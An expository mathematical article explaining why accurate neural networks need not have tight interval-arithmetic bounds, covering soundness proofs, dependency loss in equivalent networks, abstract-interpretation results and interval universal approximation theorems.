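# Why accurate neural networks do not readily yield sound interval bounds on their outputs

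## Accuracy at single inputs and ranges over sets of inputs

Neural network verification aims to prove what a trained network does on every input in a region, whereas testing measures what it does on a list of examples. The simplest verification tool is interval arithmetic. A verifier replaces each input number with an interval of permitted values, carries the intervals through the network's operations, and ends with an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can give for those inputs. Researchers have used the method on image classifiers, language-processing models and controllers of physical systems. The final interval can be far wider than the actual range of outputs, because its width depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. A network can therefore be accurate at every single input and still have interval bounds too wide to prove anything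 useful.

For any continuous function, there are networks whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to the function's true minimum and maximum. But for a given network, even a rough estimate of the smallest and largest outputs is hard to compute in general.

### Networks, boxes and ranges

A feed-forward neural network turns a list of input numbers x = (x₁, …, xₘ) into an output through a fixed series of simple operations, without loops. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) defines such networks by five rules. A constant is a network, and so is a single input xᵢ. If N₁ and N₂ are networks, so are the sum N₁ + N₂, the multiple c·N₁ for any constant c, and t(N₁). Here t is an activation function, a fixed function of one variable that is normally nonlinear. Two common choices are the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and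 the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Without a nonlinear activation, the rules would produce only weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant.

Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writes the same kind of function in a more familiar form, as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the activation function to every entry of the result. The five rules cover both these layered networks and convolutional ones. A network with several outputs consists of several such functions, one for each output.

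A box is a set of inputs in which each coordinate ranges independently over its own interval. One example is the box B on which x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1], which can serve as the input set for the small network N(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂) from Wang and colleagues. The set semantics of N maps a set of inputs S to the set N(S) of all outputs N(x) with x in S. Because N is continuous, it takes every value between its minimum and maximum on B, so N(B) is an interval, called the range of N on B. This range is easy to find because the output rises with both inputs. The minimum is at (0, 0.6) and the maximum at (1, 1), which gives [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], or roughly [0.574, 0.818]. In a larger network with weights of both signs, the output can rise and fall many times across the box, and its extremes can lie anywhere inside.

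When the exact range cannot be found, an interval [a, b] around it may be enough. The interval is a sound bound if it contains every output the network can give on the box. It is tighter the closer its ends are to the ends of the true range.

### Robustness of a classifier

The question behind most of this work is whether a classifier, a network that assigns a label to an input, keeps the same label when the input changes slightly. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. For many trained image classifiers, an attacker can find a change to the picture that is too slight for a person to notice but changes the label, for example from "stop sign" to "speed-limit sign". A classifier is robust around an input x, for perturbations of size up to r, if every input within distance r of x receives the same label as x.

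The usual measure of distance here is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. Under this norm, the inputs within r of x form a box in which each pixel i ranges over the interval [xᵢ − r, xᵢ + r]. If t is the correct label and j is another label, the margin of t over j is t's score minus j's. This margin is also a network, since the rules allow sums and scaling by −1. The classifier is robust at x exactly when every such margin has a minimum above zero on the box. With ten labels, robustness therefore depends on the lower ends of nine ranges.

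The boxes are small in each coordinate but have very many coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) describes a radius of 8/255 on that collection as fairly modest. A box around one of these images has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and even checking all of them might miss the worst input, because it may be an interior point.

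A sound lower bound above zero on every margin proves that the network is robust, even if the bounds are loose. If any of these bounds is below zero, the network may not be robust, or the bound may just be too loose to prove that it is.

### Accuracy on samples and accuracy everywhere

People usually judge a network by its sample accuracy, meaning how often it is right, or how nearly right, on a finite set of tested inputs. Uniform accuracy is a much stronger property. A network N is a δ-approximation of a target function f on a domain C if

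f(x) − δ ≤ N(x) ≤ f(x) + δ for every x in C.

A network's average and largest errors can differ considerably, even in one dimension. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, almost seventy times as much, and it occurred in narrow stretches of the input that hardly affect the average.

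Uniform accuracy is what the classical universal approximation theorem provides. In the sharp form that Berzal credits to Leshno, let t be a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, let C be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let f be a continuous function on C. Then for every δ > 0 some network with a single hidden layer,

N(x) = α₁t(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_h t(w_h·x + b_h),

is a δ-approximation of f on C. Cybenko and Funahashi had independently proved versions for sigmoid-like activations, and Hornik extended them to any bounded, continuous, non-constant activation. The exclusion of polynomials is easy to understand. If t has degree k, then every network of this form is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many hidden units it has, and polynomials of bounded degree cannot follow an arbitrary continuous function. For the other activations, a good picture is that each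 hidden unit contributes something like a step, and a staircase with enough steps can follow any continuous curve.

The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not how large it must be. Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, proves that on the order of δ⁻ⁿ hidden units are enough for n inputs, which is an astronomically large number for images. Berzal adds that the approximation theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights or that a network fitted to finite data will do well elsewhere. A trained network therefore usually has a measured accuracy on a sample but no known δ. Barron's theorem does give a rate of improvement for a restricted class of functions, with an error of at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of hidden units. However, it measures the error as a mean square,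 so it does not bound the error at the worst input.

### Uniform accuracy carries over to ranges

A two-line proof shows that if a network is accurate at every input, its range of outputs over any set of inputs is also accurate.

Suppose |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a box B. Then the smallest values of N and f on B differ by at most ε, and so do the largest.

To prove this, let x* be a point of B where f is largest. Then max N ≥ N(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε = max f − ε. Swapping N and f gives max f ≥ max N − ε, and applying both inequalities to −N and −f gives the corresponding bounds for the minima.

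Sound bounds carry over in the same way. If [a, b] contains every output of N on B, then [a − ε, b + ε] contains every value of f on B, because f(x) is always within ε of N(x). This loses some tightness. If a and b are within τ of the ends of N's range, the widened ends are within τ + 2ε of the ends of f's range, with one ε from the widening and the other from the difference between the two ranges.

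For a classifier, this means that a network is robust if it approximates a robust ideal function closely enough. Suppose that, throughout the box, the ideal function scores the correct label at least 0.3 above every other label, and each of the network's scores is within 0.1 of the ideal one. Each margin is the difference between two scores, so the network's margins differ from the ideal ones by at most 0.2. The network therefore still scores the correct label at least 0.1 above every other label throughout the box, which makes it robust there.

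The lemma bounds the range of one function only if we already know the range of the other, as well as ε. In image classification, f is the judgement of a careful human observer, which nobody can write down as a formula. The number ε is no easier to find, because the claim that |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x in B is itself a claim about the range of N − f on B. The difficulty with sets of inputs therefore lies in computing the range, since uniform accuracy guarantees that a network has nearly the right range on every box but provides no procedure for finding it.

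### How far samples can fix a range

Evaluating the network at many points of the box can prove bounds on its range only if there is a known limit on how fast the output changes between those points. This limit is usually expressed as a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm if |f(x) − f(y)| is never more than L times the largest coordinate difference between x and y.

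When L = 1 and the domain is the unit box [0,1]¹⁰, a grid can give a sound upper bound that exceeds the true maximum of f by at most 0.05. The grid divides the box into 10¹⁰ cubes of side 0.1, and we evaluate f at the centre of each. Every point in the box lies within 0.05 of some centre, so the true maximum lies between M, the largest value found, and M + 0.05, which is therefore the bound we need.

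In the worst case, no choice of points does better than the grid. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) gives the argument in both directions. Suppose someone makes fewer than 10¹⁰ evaluations and every evaluation returns 0. A cube of side 0.1 centred on each tested point has volume 10⁻¹⁰, so the cubes together have volume below 1 and must leave some point z of the box uncovered. Let s be the distance from z to the nearest tested point, which is more than 0.05. The zero function fits the observed values, but so does the bump max(0, s − ‖x − z‖), which has Lipschitz constant 1, is zero at every tested point and reaches height s at z. A sound upper bound must therefore be at least s, which is more than 0.05 too high if the true function is zero everywhere. Choosing each point based on earlier values does not help, because those values were all 0.

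In general the count is of order (L/2ε)ⁿ for n inputs and precision ε. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) proves this bound for finding a point whose value is within ε of the optimum. The count depends somewhat on the task. If an estimate of the maximum may err by 0.05 on either side, we can use cubes of side 0.2 and report M + 0.05, which takes 5¹⁰ evaluations, a little under ten million. This reduces the count by a factor of a thousand here, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Derivatives also help only to a limited extent. If the gradient rather than the function has a Lipschitz constant L, Benning shows that the count falls to order (L/ε)ⁿᐟ², and that querying gradients brings no further gain in the worst case, since a smooth bump can be flat at every tested point.

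A computer can evaluate a small network 10¹⁰ times, but not the 10³⁰⁷² times that the same calculation gives for a unit box with as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image. The count depends on the product of L and the box's width, however, and robustness boxes are much narrower than the unit box. With L = 1 and a width of 16/255, one evaluation at the centre would bound every output in the box to within 0.032. A small Lipschitz constant can therefore help prove robustness, but it has to be established first. The most obvious way to guarantee a bound on it is to multiply one factor per layer, and when the factors exceed 1 the product soon becomes too large to help.

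Without a bound on the Lipschitz constant, no number of samples can guarantee a value near a function's maximum. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) prove this in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* for every sampling strategy, including adaptive and random ones. For any strategy, number of evaluations, shortfall, and probability below 1, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant whose maximum exceeds the best tested value by at least that shortfall, with at least that probability. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem because one can choose a ball so small that the random points miss it with at least that probability, then put a spike of any height inside it.

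Knowing that the target is itself a small neural network does not rescue the situation. Berner and colleagues consider all ReLU networks with d inputs and L layers (L is now the depth) of width at most 3d, whose coefficients are at most c in size. To recover every such network to within 1/1024 at all inputs of the unit box, any learning method whatever needs at least

2ᵈ · cᵈᴸ · (3d)ᵈ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾

samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2 this is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If a small mean-square error is enough, standard theory gives a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d. The result does leave room for targets about which more is known. A polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, for instance, is fixed exactly by its values at m points.

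These limits apply to anyone who can only evaluate a function at individual inputs. A network's owner also has its weights, which every verification method uses.

### Computing with simple supersets

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing computer programs, is a general framework for bounding the outputs of a computation over a set of inputs. Following an arbitrary set exactly through a computation is usually infeasible, because its shape becomes more and more complicated. Abstract interpretation therefore replaces each set with a shape that contains it, chosen from a simple family such as boxes. Each operation of the program gets a counterpart that works on shapes, and the counterpart's output shape must contain every result that the operation can produce from points in the input shape. If every step meets this requirement, the final shape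 contains every possible output. Wang and colleagues state this as a soundness theorem for networks and boxes, where the counterparts are the rules of interval arithmetic.

It is easy to make interval bounds contain every possible value, but hard to keep them precise. For example, the two coordinates are equal at every point on the diagonal of a square, yet the smallest box around that diagonal is the entire square. The box keeps the interval for each coordinate but drops the relation between them, so all later steps must allow for combinations that never occur.

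A third property, completeness, applies to procedures rather than individual bounds. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves every true property of the kind it handles and refutes every false one. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it can fail to prove a property that holds. Baader and colleagues remark that the classical universal approximation theorem would be enough for their purposes if they used a complete verifier, because the verifier would eventually confirm that a network approximating a robust function closely enough is itself robust. They object that complete verifiers do not scale.

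Whether a bound is sound, whether it is tight and whether it can be computed in reasonable time are separate questions. The interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for every network and requires no computation, but it is useless. The interval from the smallest to the largest output on a thousand random inputs takes little computation and may be close to the true range, but it lies inside that range and is sound only if the samples happen to hit both extremes. If a Lipschitz constant is known, the grid from the previous argument gives a sound bound that can be made as tight as desired, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

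### Four terms from complexity theory

Computer scientists conventionally call a yes-or-no problem tractable if it is in the class P, meaning that some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Checking whether a network's output at one given input exceeds a threshold is in P.

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, though finding the certificate may be much harder. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The certificate is an assignment that does. Deciding whether the output exceeds 0.7 somewhere on this box has the same form if inputs have finite precision, since any input in the box with an output above 0.7 is a certificate.

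In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short certificate. The standard example asks whether a formula is true under all assignments, and one failing assignment refutes it. Robustness is a question of this type because one mislabelled input in the box disproves it, whereas a proof has to cover every input. Most researchers believe that some coNP problems are outside NP, which would mean that some true statements of this universal kind have no short proofs.

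A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would make P and NP equal, which few people expect. Hardness concerns a problem's worst instances, and many others may be easy. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether n stones of whole-number weights can be split into two piles of equal weight. Nesterov constructs a polynomial of degree four in n variables that is never negative and reaches zero exactly when such a split exists, so finding the smallest value of a quartic polynomial is also NP-hard. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since every coefficient of the polynomial is known, whereas the sampling bounds come from missing information and hold even with unlimited computing power.

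## How interval bounds are computed, and why identical functions get different bounds

Interval arithmetic evaluates the network once, in the usual order, but carries two numbers through each operation instead of one. The work grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the method avoids the exponential computation that a grid requires. However, two networks that compute the same function can get very different intervals.

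### The rules

Wang and colleagues give one rule for each of the five ways of building a network. Let B be a box in which each input xᵢ ranges over [lᵢ, uᵢ].

- A constant c gets the interval [c, c].
- An input xᵢ gets the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ].
- If N₁ has the interval [a, b] and N₂ has [a′, b′], then N₁ + N₂ gets [a + a′, b + b′].
- The multiple c·N₁ gets [ca, cb] if c is at least 0, and [cb, ca] if c is negative.
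- If the activation t is non-decreasing, t(N₁) gets [t(a), t(b)].

The interval for the whole network is N#(B). The last rule works because a non-decreasing function takes its smallest value at the left end of an interval and its largest at the right end. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are all non-decreasing. For an activation that rises and falls, the verifier would have to solve a small optimisation problem to find the minimum and maximum of t between a and b.

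For the earlier neuron σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1], scaling the interval for x₂ by 0.5 gives [0.3, 0.5]. Adding [0, 1] gives [0.3, 1.5], and applying the sigmoid to both ends gives [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], which is the neuron's exact range.

In practice, verifiers process a whole layer at a time. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the rule for a layer Wx + b in matrix form. Let l and u be the vectors of lower and upper ends of the layer's inputs. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the matrix W with zeros in place of its positive ones. Then

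lower ends = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,
upper ends = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The split by sign is necessary because a negative weight reverses which end of an input interval gives the minimum, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. For example, on the unit square, 2x₁ − 3x₂ is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so its interval is [−3, 2]. A ReLU layer then applies ReLU to the vector of lower ends and the vector of upper ends.

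### Why the result is always sound

The proof that N(x) lies in N#(B) for every x in B is an induction on the way the network is built.

Fix a point x in B. A constant c lies in [c, c], and xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ] because x is in the box. Suppose N₁(x) lies in [a, b] and N₂(x) lies in [a′, b′]. Adding the inequalities a ≤ N₁(x) ≤ b and a′ ≤ N₂(x) ≤ b′ shows that the sum lies in [a + a′, b + b′]. Multiplying the first pair by c keeps the inequalities if c is at least 0 and reverses them if c is negative, which the scaling rule allows for. If t is non-decreasing, then t(a) ≤ t(N₁(x)) ≤ t(b). Every network is built from finitely many of these steps, so the claim holds for every network at x and, since x was arbitrary, throughout the box.

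The argument treats one input x at a time, so it holds whether or not N₁ reaches a at the same input where N₂ reaches a′. The rule for sums does not check this. Omitting the check keeps the rules simple but also makes them lose precision.

The proof assumes exact real arithmetic. A floating-point program can keep the guarantee by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up.

Baader and colleagues note two further properties of the rules. If one box lies inside another, its interval bounds lie inside the other's, so shrinking the input box never widens the bounds. On a box that consists of a single point x, the bounds are [N(x), N(x)], which is the same as ordinary evaluation, so testing a network at individual inputs cannot show whether its bounds on larger boxes are tight or loose.

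### Where the extra width comes from

The simplest example of this loss of precision, which Baader and colleagues also use, is the expression x − x for x in [0, 1], which always equals 0. The rules turn the first x into [0, 1] and −x into [−1, 0], and their sum is [−1, 1]. To reach −1, the first x would have to be 0 and the second 1, which cannot happen because both are the same number. The rules include this case because the two intervals do not record that they came from the same input.

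If a formula contains each input only once, this cannot occur and the interval bounds are exact. In such a formula, the two parts of a sum N₁ + N₂ depend on different inputs. Since the inputs of a box vary independently, a single point of the box can minimize both parts, and another can maximize both. Scaling and activations preserve exactness. This is why σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂) got its exact range, and why every neuron in the first layer of a layered network does too, since it applies an activation to one weighted sum of the inputs. The bounds can first become inexact in the second layer, where each neuron adds up first-layer neurons that share inputs.

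Interval bounds become loose when two quantities that depend on the same input change the output in opposite directions and partly cancel. An input can occur twice without this happening. On [0, 1], the expression x + x gets the interval [0, 2], which is exact because both copies are smallest at the same point and largest at the same point.

These losses can compound in a deep network. Consider two inputs u and v, each in [−1, 1], and a first layer that computes s = u + v and d = u − v. A second layer computes ½(s + d) and ½(s − d), which equal u and v. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both s and d, and then [−2, 2] for both outputs, although their true range is [−1, 1]. Every further pair of such layers doubles the width. After ten pairs, the bounds are [−1024, 1024] for a network that returns its inputs unchanged and has no weight larger than 1. Le and colleagues report that interval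 bounds on deep networks often become too wide to be useful, and they attribute this to the correlations between neurons that the method discards at every layer.

The matrix rule gives a general formula for this growth. Subtracting the lower ends from the upper ends leaves widths of |W|(u − l), where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never increases a width. The widths at the output of a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L are therefore at most

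|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| (u − l).

If all the ReLUs are active throughout the box, the network multiplies differences between inputs by the ordinary product W_L ⋯ W₁. Positive and negative terms can cancel in that product, as they do completely in the example with s and d, but not in the product of absolute values, where no term is negative.

A network that Baader and colleagues use to compute the smaller of two numbers shows the same effect in a useful component. It is

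½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

If x is in [5, 9] and y is in [0, 1], the smaller number is always y, so the true range is [0, 1]. On this box the second and fourth terms are zero, and the formula reduces to ½((x + y) − (x − y)). The rules give [5, 10] for x + y and [4, 9] for x − y, so half the difference is bounded by [−2, 3]. The true output does not depend on x, but these bounds are wider than the true range by the full width of x's interval.

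An input box can lose the dependence between inputs before the network computes anything. Le and colleagues studied a neural decoder that reconstructs an image from a list of radio symbols. An unknown phase error turns all the symbols by the same angle, but a box with a separate interval for every received coordinate also admits cases in which each symbol turns by a different angle. They therefore placed the rotation in front of the decoder as an extra linear layer and put intervals only on the rotation's two coordinates. For their large decoder, the median proven bound on the reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to ten degrees, they could certify 192 cases as safe, compared with 19 for a decoder trained in the same way but verified with separate intervals. Their verifier was more precise than interval arithmetic in the later layers, but it could not recover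 a relation missing from the input box.

Methods that carry linear functions of the inputs through the network, instead of intervals, keep part of the dependence. Boetius and colleagues note that such methods make no error on a composition of linear maps, so they would return exactly [−1, 1] in the example with s and d.

### One function, several networks

The loss depends on how a formula combines its parts, so rewriting the formula can change the bounds without changing the function. Let f be the function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Two ReLU networks that compute f exactly are

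P(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),
Q(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

When x is below 0, every ReLU in P is zero and P(x) = 1. Between 0 and 1, only the first ReLU is active and P(x) = 1 − x. Above 1, both are active and P(x) = 1 − x + x − 1 = 0. For Q, the inner part 1 − ReLU(x) is 1 when x is below 0 and 1 − x when x is above 0, and the outer ReLU replaces negative values with 0.

Now let x range over [0, K] for some K of at least 1, so that the true range is [0, 1]. In P, ReLU(x) has the interval [0, K], and 1 − ReLU(x) has [1 − K, 1]. The other term, ReLU(x − 1), has [0, K − 1]. The sum is

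P#([0, K]) = [1 − K, K].

In Q, the inner part has the same interval [1 − K, 1], and the outer ReLU turns it into

Q#([0, K]) = [0, 1].

For K = 10, P has bounds of [−9, 10], while Q's bounds match its exact range. P's lower bound of −9 combines ReLU(x) = 10, which requires x = 10, with ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which requires x ≤ 1. Q contains x only once, so its bounds cannot combine results from different values of x.

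With K = 1, P's bounds are [0, 1], which is exact because the second ReLU is always zero on [0, 1] and there are no terms to cancel. Cutting a larger box into pieces also tightens the bounds. On a piece [a, a + w] to the right of 1, P's true value is 0 and its computed interval is [−w, w], so narrower pieces give tighter bounds. For example, keeping [0, 1] as one piece and cutting the rest of [0, 10] into 90 pieces of width 0.1 is enough to prove that P stays within [−0.1, 1]. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs if every coordinate has to be cut.

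Baader and colleagues give another pair of networks, n₁ and n₂, for the same function f. On the box [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives bounds of [0, 3/2] for n₁ and [0, 1] for n₂. They use the pair to explain why the classical approximation theorem does not settle whether interval arithmetic can verify accurate networks. Both networks compute f exactly, but if each end of the bounds must be within ¼ of the corresponding end of the true range, only n₂ meets the requirement.

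The same thing can happen in the last step of a robustness proof. Suppose the correct label's score is h + 1 and another label's score is h, where h is a neuron with the interval [0, 10]. The margin between them is always 1, so the correct label always scores higher. If the verifier computes an interval for each score and then subtracts, it gets [1, 11] − [0, 10] = [−9, 11], which doesn't rule out a negative margin. If it first subtracts the weights of the two scores, h cancels and the margin has the interval [1, 1].

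There is no limit to how far apart the bounds of equal networks can be. Take any network N and any box B on which the first input has an interval of width w > 0. For a positive number c, the network

N′(x) = N(x) + c·x₁ + (−c)·x₁

computes the same function as N. By the rules, its interval on B extends c·w further than N's in each direction, and c can be as large as we like. If N approximates a target f to within ε at every input, then so does N′, even when ε = 0. It follows that no bound on the width of N#(B) can be deduced from the accuracy of N, however good that accuracy is.

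Accuracy does set a minimum width for the interval bounds. The bounds must contain the network's range, whose ends lie within ε of the ends of f's range, so their width is at least that of f's range minus 2ε. A maximum width has to be derived from the weights, as with the product of absolute values above.

A simple clean-up would delete the superfluous pair in N′, but the redundancy in P is harder to see because ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) are different functions that cancel only in part, and only for some inputs. The construction rules out any general guarantee based on accuracy alone. It does not imply that training produces networks like N′, or determine how loose the bounds of a particular trained network are.

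### The same dependence in program analysis

Computer scientists encountered this phenomenon in ordinary programs well before they applied interval arithmetic to neural networks. They call a property of a program extensional if it depends only on the function the program computes, and intensional if it also depends on how the program is written. Running time, for example, is intensional.

*Abstract Extensionality* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2020) uses two short loops to show that programs computing the same function can get different interval bounds. The first sets x to 10 and subtracts 1 as long as x is greater than 0. The second sets x to 10 and subtracts 2 as long as x is greater than 1. Both end with x = 0. At the start of each pass through either loop, interval analysis finds x in [0, 10]. The first loop stops when x is at most 0, which leaves only x = 0. The second stops when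 x is at most 1, which leaves [0, 1], because the interval does not record that x is always even. Programs computing different functions can also get the same bounds. A third program starts at −9 and adds 2 as long as x is negative. It ends with x = 1, and its analysis also gives [0, 1].

The main theorem of Bruni and colleagues covers abstract interpretation in general. An abstract domain is the family of shapes that an analysis uses, such as boxes. Bruni and colleagues call a domain trivial if it represents every set exactly or if its only shape contains everything. They prove that a domain is trivial if and only if programs that compute the same function always receive the same analysis. In every other domain, some pair of programs computes the same function but receives different analyses.

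The theorem holds for a simple programming language with assignments, conditions and loops. It assumes that a non-trivial domain has a shape for the empty set, that an algorithm can decide whether a given state of the program's variables belongs to a given shape, and that the best approximation of each single expression and assignment is computable.

For a large class of domains that includes intervals, the proof by Bruni and colleagues gives a mechanical way to turn any program into an equivalent one whose analysis is imprecise for at least one set of inputs. Their example starts with an instruction that adds 1 to x, where x is 1 or 3 and another variable y is 0. Interval analysis of this instruction gives x in [2, 4] and y = 0. They then wrap the instruction in a test of whether x is 1 or 3, and inside it they add a branch that sets y to 2 and x to 0 if x is neither 1 nor 3. No execution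 reaches that branch, but the interval analysis represents x as [1, 3], which includes 2, so it must account for the branch. It therefore gives x in [0, 4] and y in [0, 2]. However, they also prove that for infinitely many domains, no computable procedure can do the reverse and remove such false alarms from all programs.

The theorem of Bruni and colleagues does not apply directly to neural networks. It assumes the best approximation for every expression, however long, so all the loss of precision comes from the way commands follow one another. A feed-forward network is one long expression, so under this assumption its interval would be its exact range. Interval arithmetic on networks loses precision inside the expression, a loss that Bruni and colleagues set aside to keep their presentation simple. For networks, the argument with N′ leads to the same conclusion by more elementary means.

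The underlying cause is the same in both settings. The best approximation of a step is the smallest allowed shape that contains all of its possible results. Combining the best approximations of two steps need not give the best approximation of the two together. For example, we can compute x − x, with x in [0, 1], in two steps. The first turns x into the pair (x, x), and the smallest box around the resulting diagonal is the unit square. The second subtracts one coordinate from the other, and its exact range on the unit square is [−1, 1]. Each step uses the tightest possible box, but the smallest interval for the whole expression is [0, 0].

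An analysis is complete for a program if it always returns the smallest shape around the program's true results. In *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues say that completeness for all programs and inputs is very rare and holds only for straightforward domains. They study a weaker property, local completeness, which requires precision only for a particular set of inputs. The analysis of network P is locally complete on the box [0, 1] but not on [0, 10].

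Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) explain in *Elusive but Coverable* that the shape of the intermediate set does not loosen the bounds if the second step is locally complete, meaning complete for the particular set that the first step produces. On the diagonal of the unit square, subtraction fails this condition, but addition satisfies it because the sums fill [0, 2] whether one uses the diagonal or the whole square.

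Carpenter and Giacobazzi also prove that for any non-trivial domain and any fixed set of inputs, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which the analysis is locally complete. The result concerns a full programming language, in which even whether a program stops is undecidable, and it does not carry over to feed-forward networks. A ReLU network with rational weights consists of finitely many linear pieces, so an algorithm can in principle compute its exact range on a box with rational endpoints and compare it with the interval bounds. The obstacle for networks is the time this takes.

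Some recent work aims to reduce the dependence on program text or to show when it does not worsen the result. *Logics for Extensional, Locally Complete Analysis via Domain Refinements* (Ascari, Bruni and Gori, 2023) adds proof rules that can derive every valid statement of the kind it considers, however the program is written. *The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) still analyzes the program as written, and provides a logic for proving that the analysis result on a given input is the best the domain allows.

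## Networks whose interval bounds come close to the true range

A perfectly accurate network, such as N′, can have arbitrarily loose interval bounds. Another network for the same function may still have tight bounds, as with P and Q, and if the function is continuous, such a network always exists. Baader and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues extended the result to most activation functions in common use.

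### Interval approximation

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain C. For a box B in C, let l and u be the smallest and largest values of f on B, and let [a, b] be the interval bounds N#(B) of a network N. The network is a δ-interval approximation of f if, for every box B in C,

l − δ ≤ a ≤ l + δ and u − δ ≤ b ≤ u + δ.

A single network has to meet this condition on all boxes, from individual points to the largest box that fits into C.

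On a box containing only the point x, l and u both equal f(x), and a and b both equal N(x). The condition then reduces to f(x) − δ ≤ N(x) ≤ f(x) + δ, so every δ-interval approximation is also a δ-approximation. The converse is false. The network P computes its target exactly, so it is a δ-approximation for every δ > 0. However, its bounds on [0, 10] are [−9, 10] and the true range is [0, 1], so it is not a δ-interval approximation for any δ below 9.

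Accuracy guarantees half of the condition. It puts the ends of the network's range within δ of the ends of f's range, and the bounds contain the network's range, so a ≤ l + δ and b ≥ u − δ. Accuracy does not guarantee the other half, a ≥ l − δ and b ≤ u + δ, which limits how far the bounds may extend beyond f's range.

The interval N#(B) contains every output of N on B, so it can be used to verify N without widening, but it may miss up to δ of f's range at each end. Baader and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] and a network built for δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], but the network's interval bounds are [−2, 1.2], which leaves out the top 0.8 of the range. Moving both ends outwards by δ gives [−3.6, 2.8], which contains f's range. For any box B with N#(B) = [a, b], the interval [a − δ, b + δ] is a sound bound for f, and its ends are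 at most 2δ from the ends of f's range.

### The existence theorems

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and let t be a squashable activation function. Wang and colleagues proved that for every δ > 0, some network whose only activation function is t is a δ-interval approximation of f. Baader and colleagues had earlier proved the case in which t is ReLU. For a function with several outputs, one can build a separate network for each output.

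An activation function is squashable if it never decreases and has two different finite limits, one at minus infinity and one at plus infinity, or if the five rules for networks can build such a function from copies of it. Sigmoid and tanh have these limits already. ReLU grows without limit, but the combination

ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x))

is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, and stays there. It is the mirror image of the network Q. The same formula, t(1 − t(−x)), works for softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of ReLU, and gives a function with limits 0 and about 1.31. It also works for the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat part of ReLU with a curve that approaches −1. In that case the limits are −1 and 2.

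The theorem does not hold for networks with a polynomial activation and a fixed number of layers, because they cannot approximate some continuous functions even at single points. Baader and colleagues say their result also holds for relaxations more precise than intervals.

### Why a grid is enough for points but not for boxes

A standard way to approximate f at single points is to divide the domain into small cells and build an indicator for each, a function that is 1 on the cell and 0 elsewhere. The approximation is the sum of these indicators, each multiplied by a value that f takes in its cell. At a single input only one indicator is 1, so the sum is close to f.

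This sum can have very loose interval bounds on a box that covers several cells. Suppose that f equals 1 on [0, 10], and divide that interval into ten cells of width 1. The ten indicators add up to 1 at every input. But each indicator takes both 0 and 1 as values over [0, 10], so its interval is [0, 1], and interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [0, 10]. These bounds allow for all ten indicators being 0 at once, or all ten being 1. A finer grid gives looser bounds, with a hundred cells giving [0, 100].

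Adding an indicator for every larger interval made of neighbouring cells raises the lower bound. There are 55 intervals in all, counting the single cells. The indicator of [0, 10] is 1 at every input, so its bounds are [1, 1], and the sum of all 55 indicators has the bounds [1, 55]. The sum is now too large even at single inputs, because a point in the first cell, for example, lies in ten of the intervals. If the network then replaces any sum above 1 with 1, the output is correct at every input and the interval bounds shrink to [1, 1].

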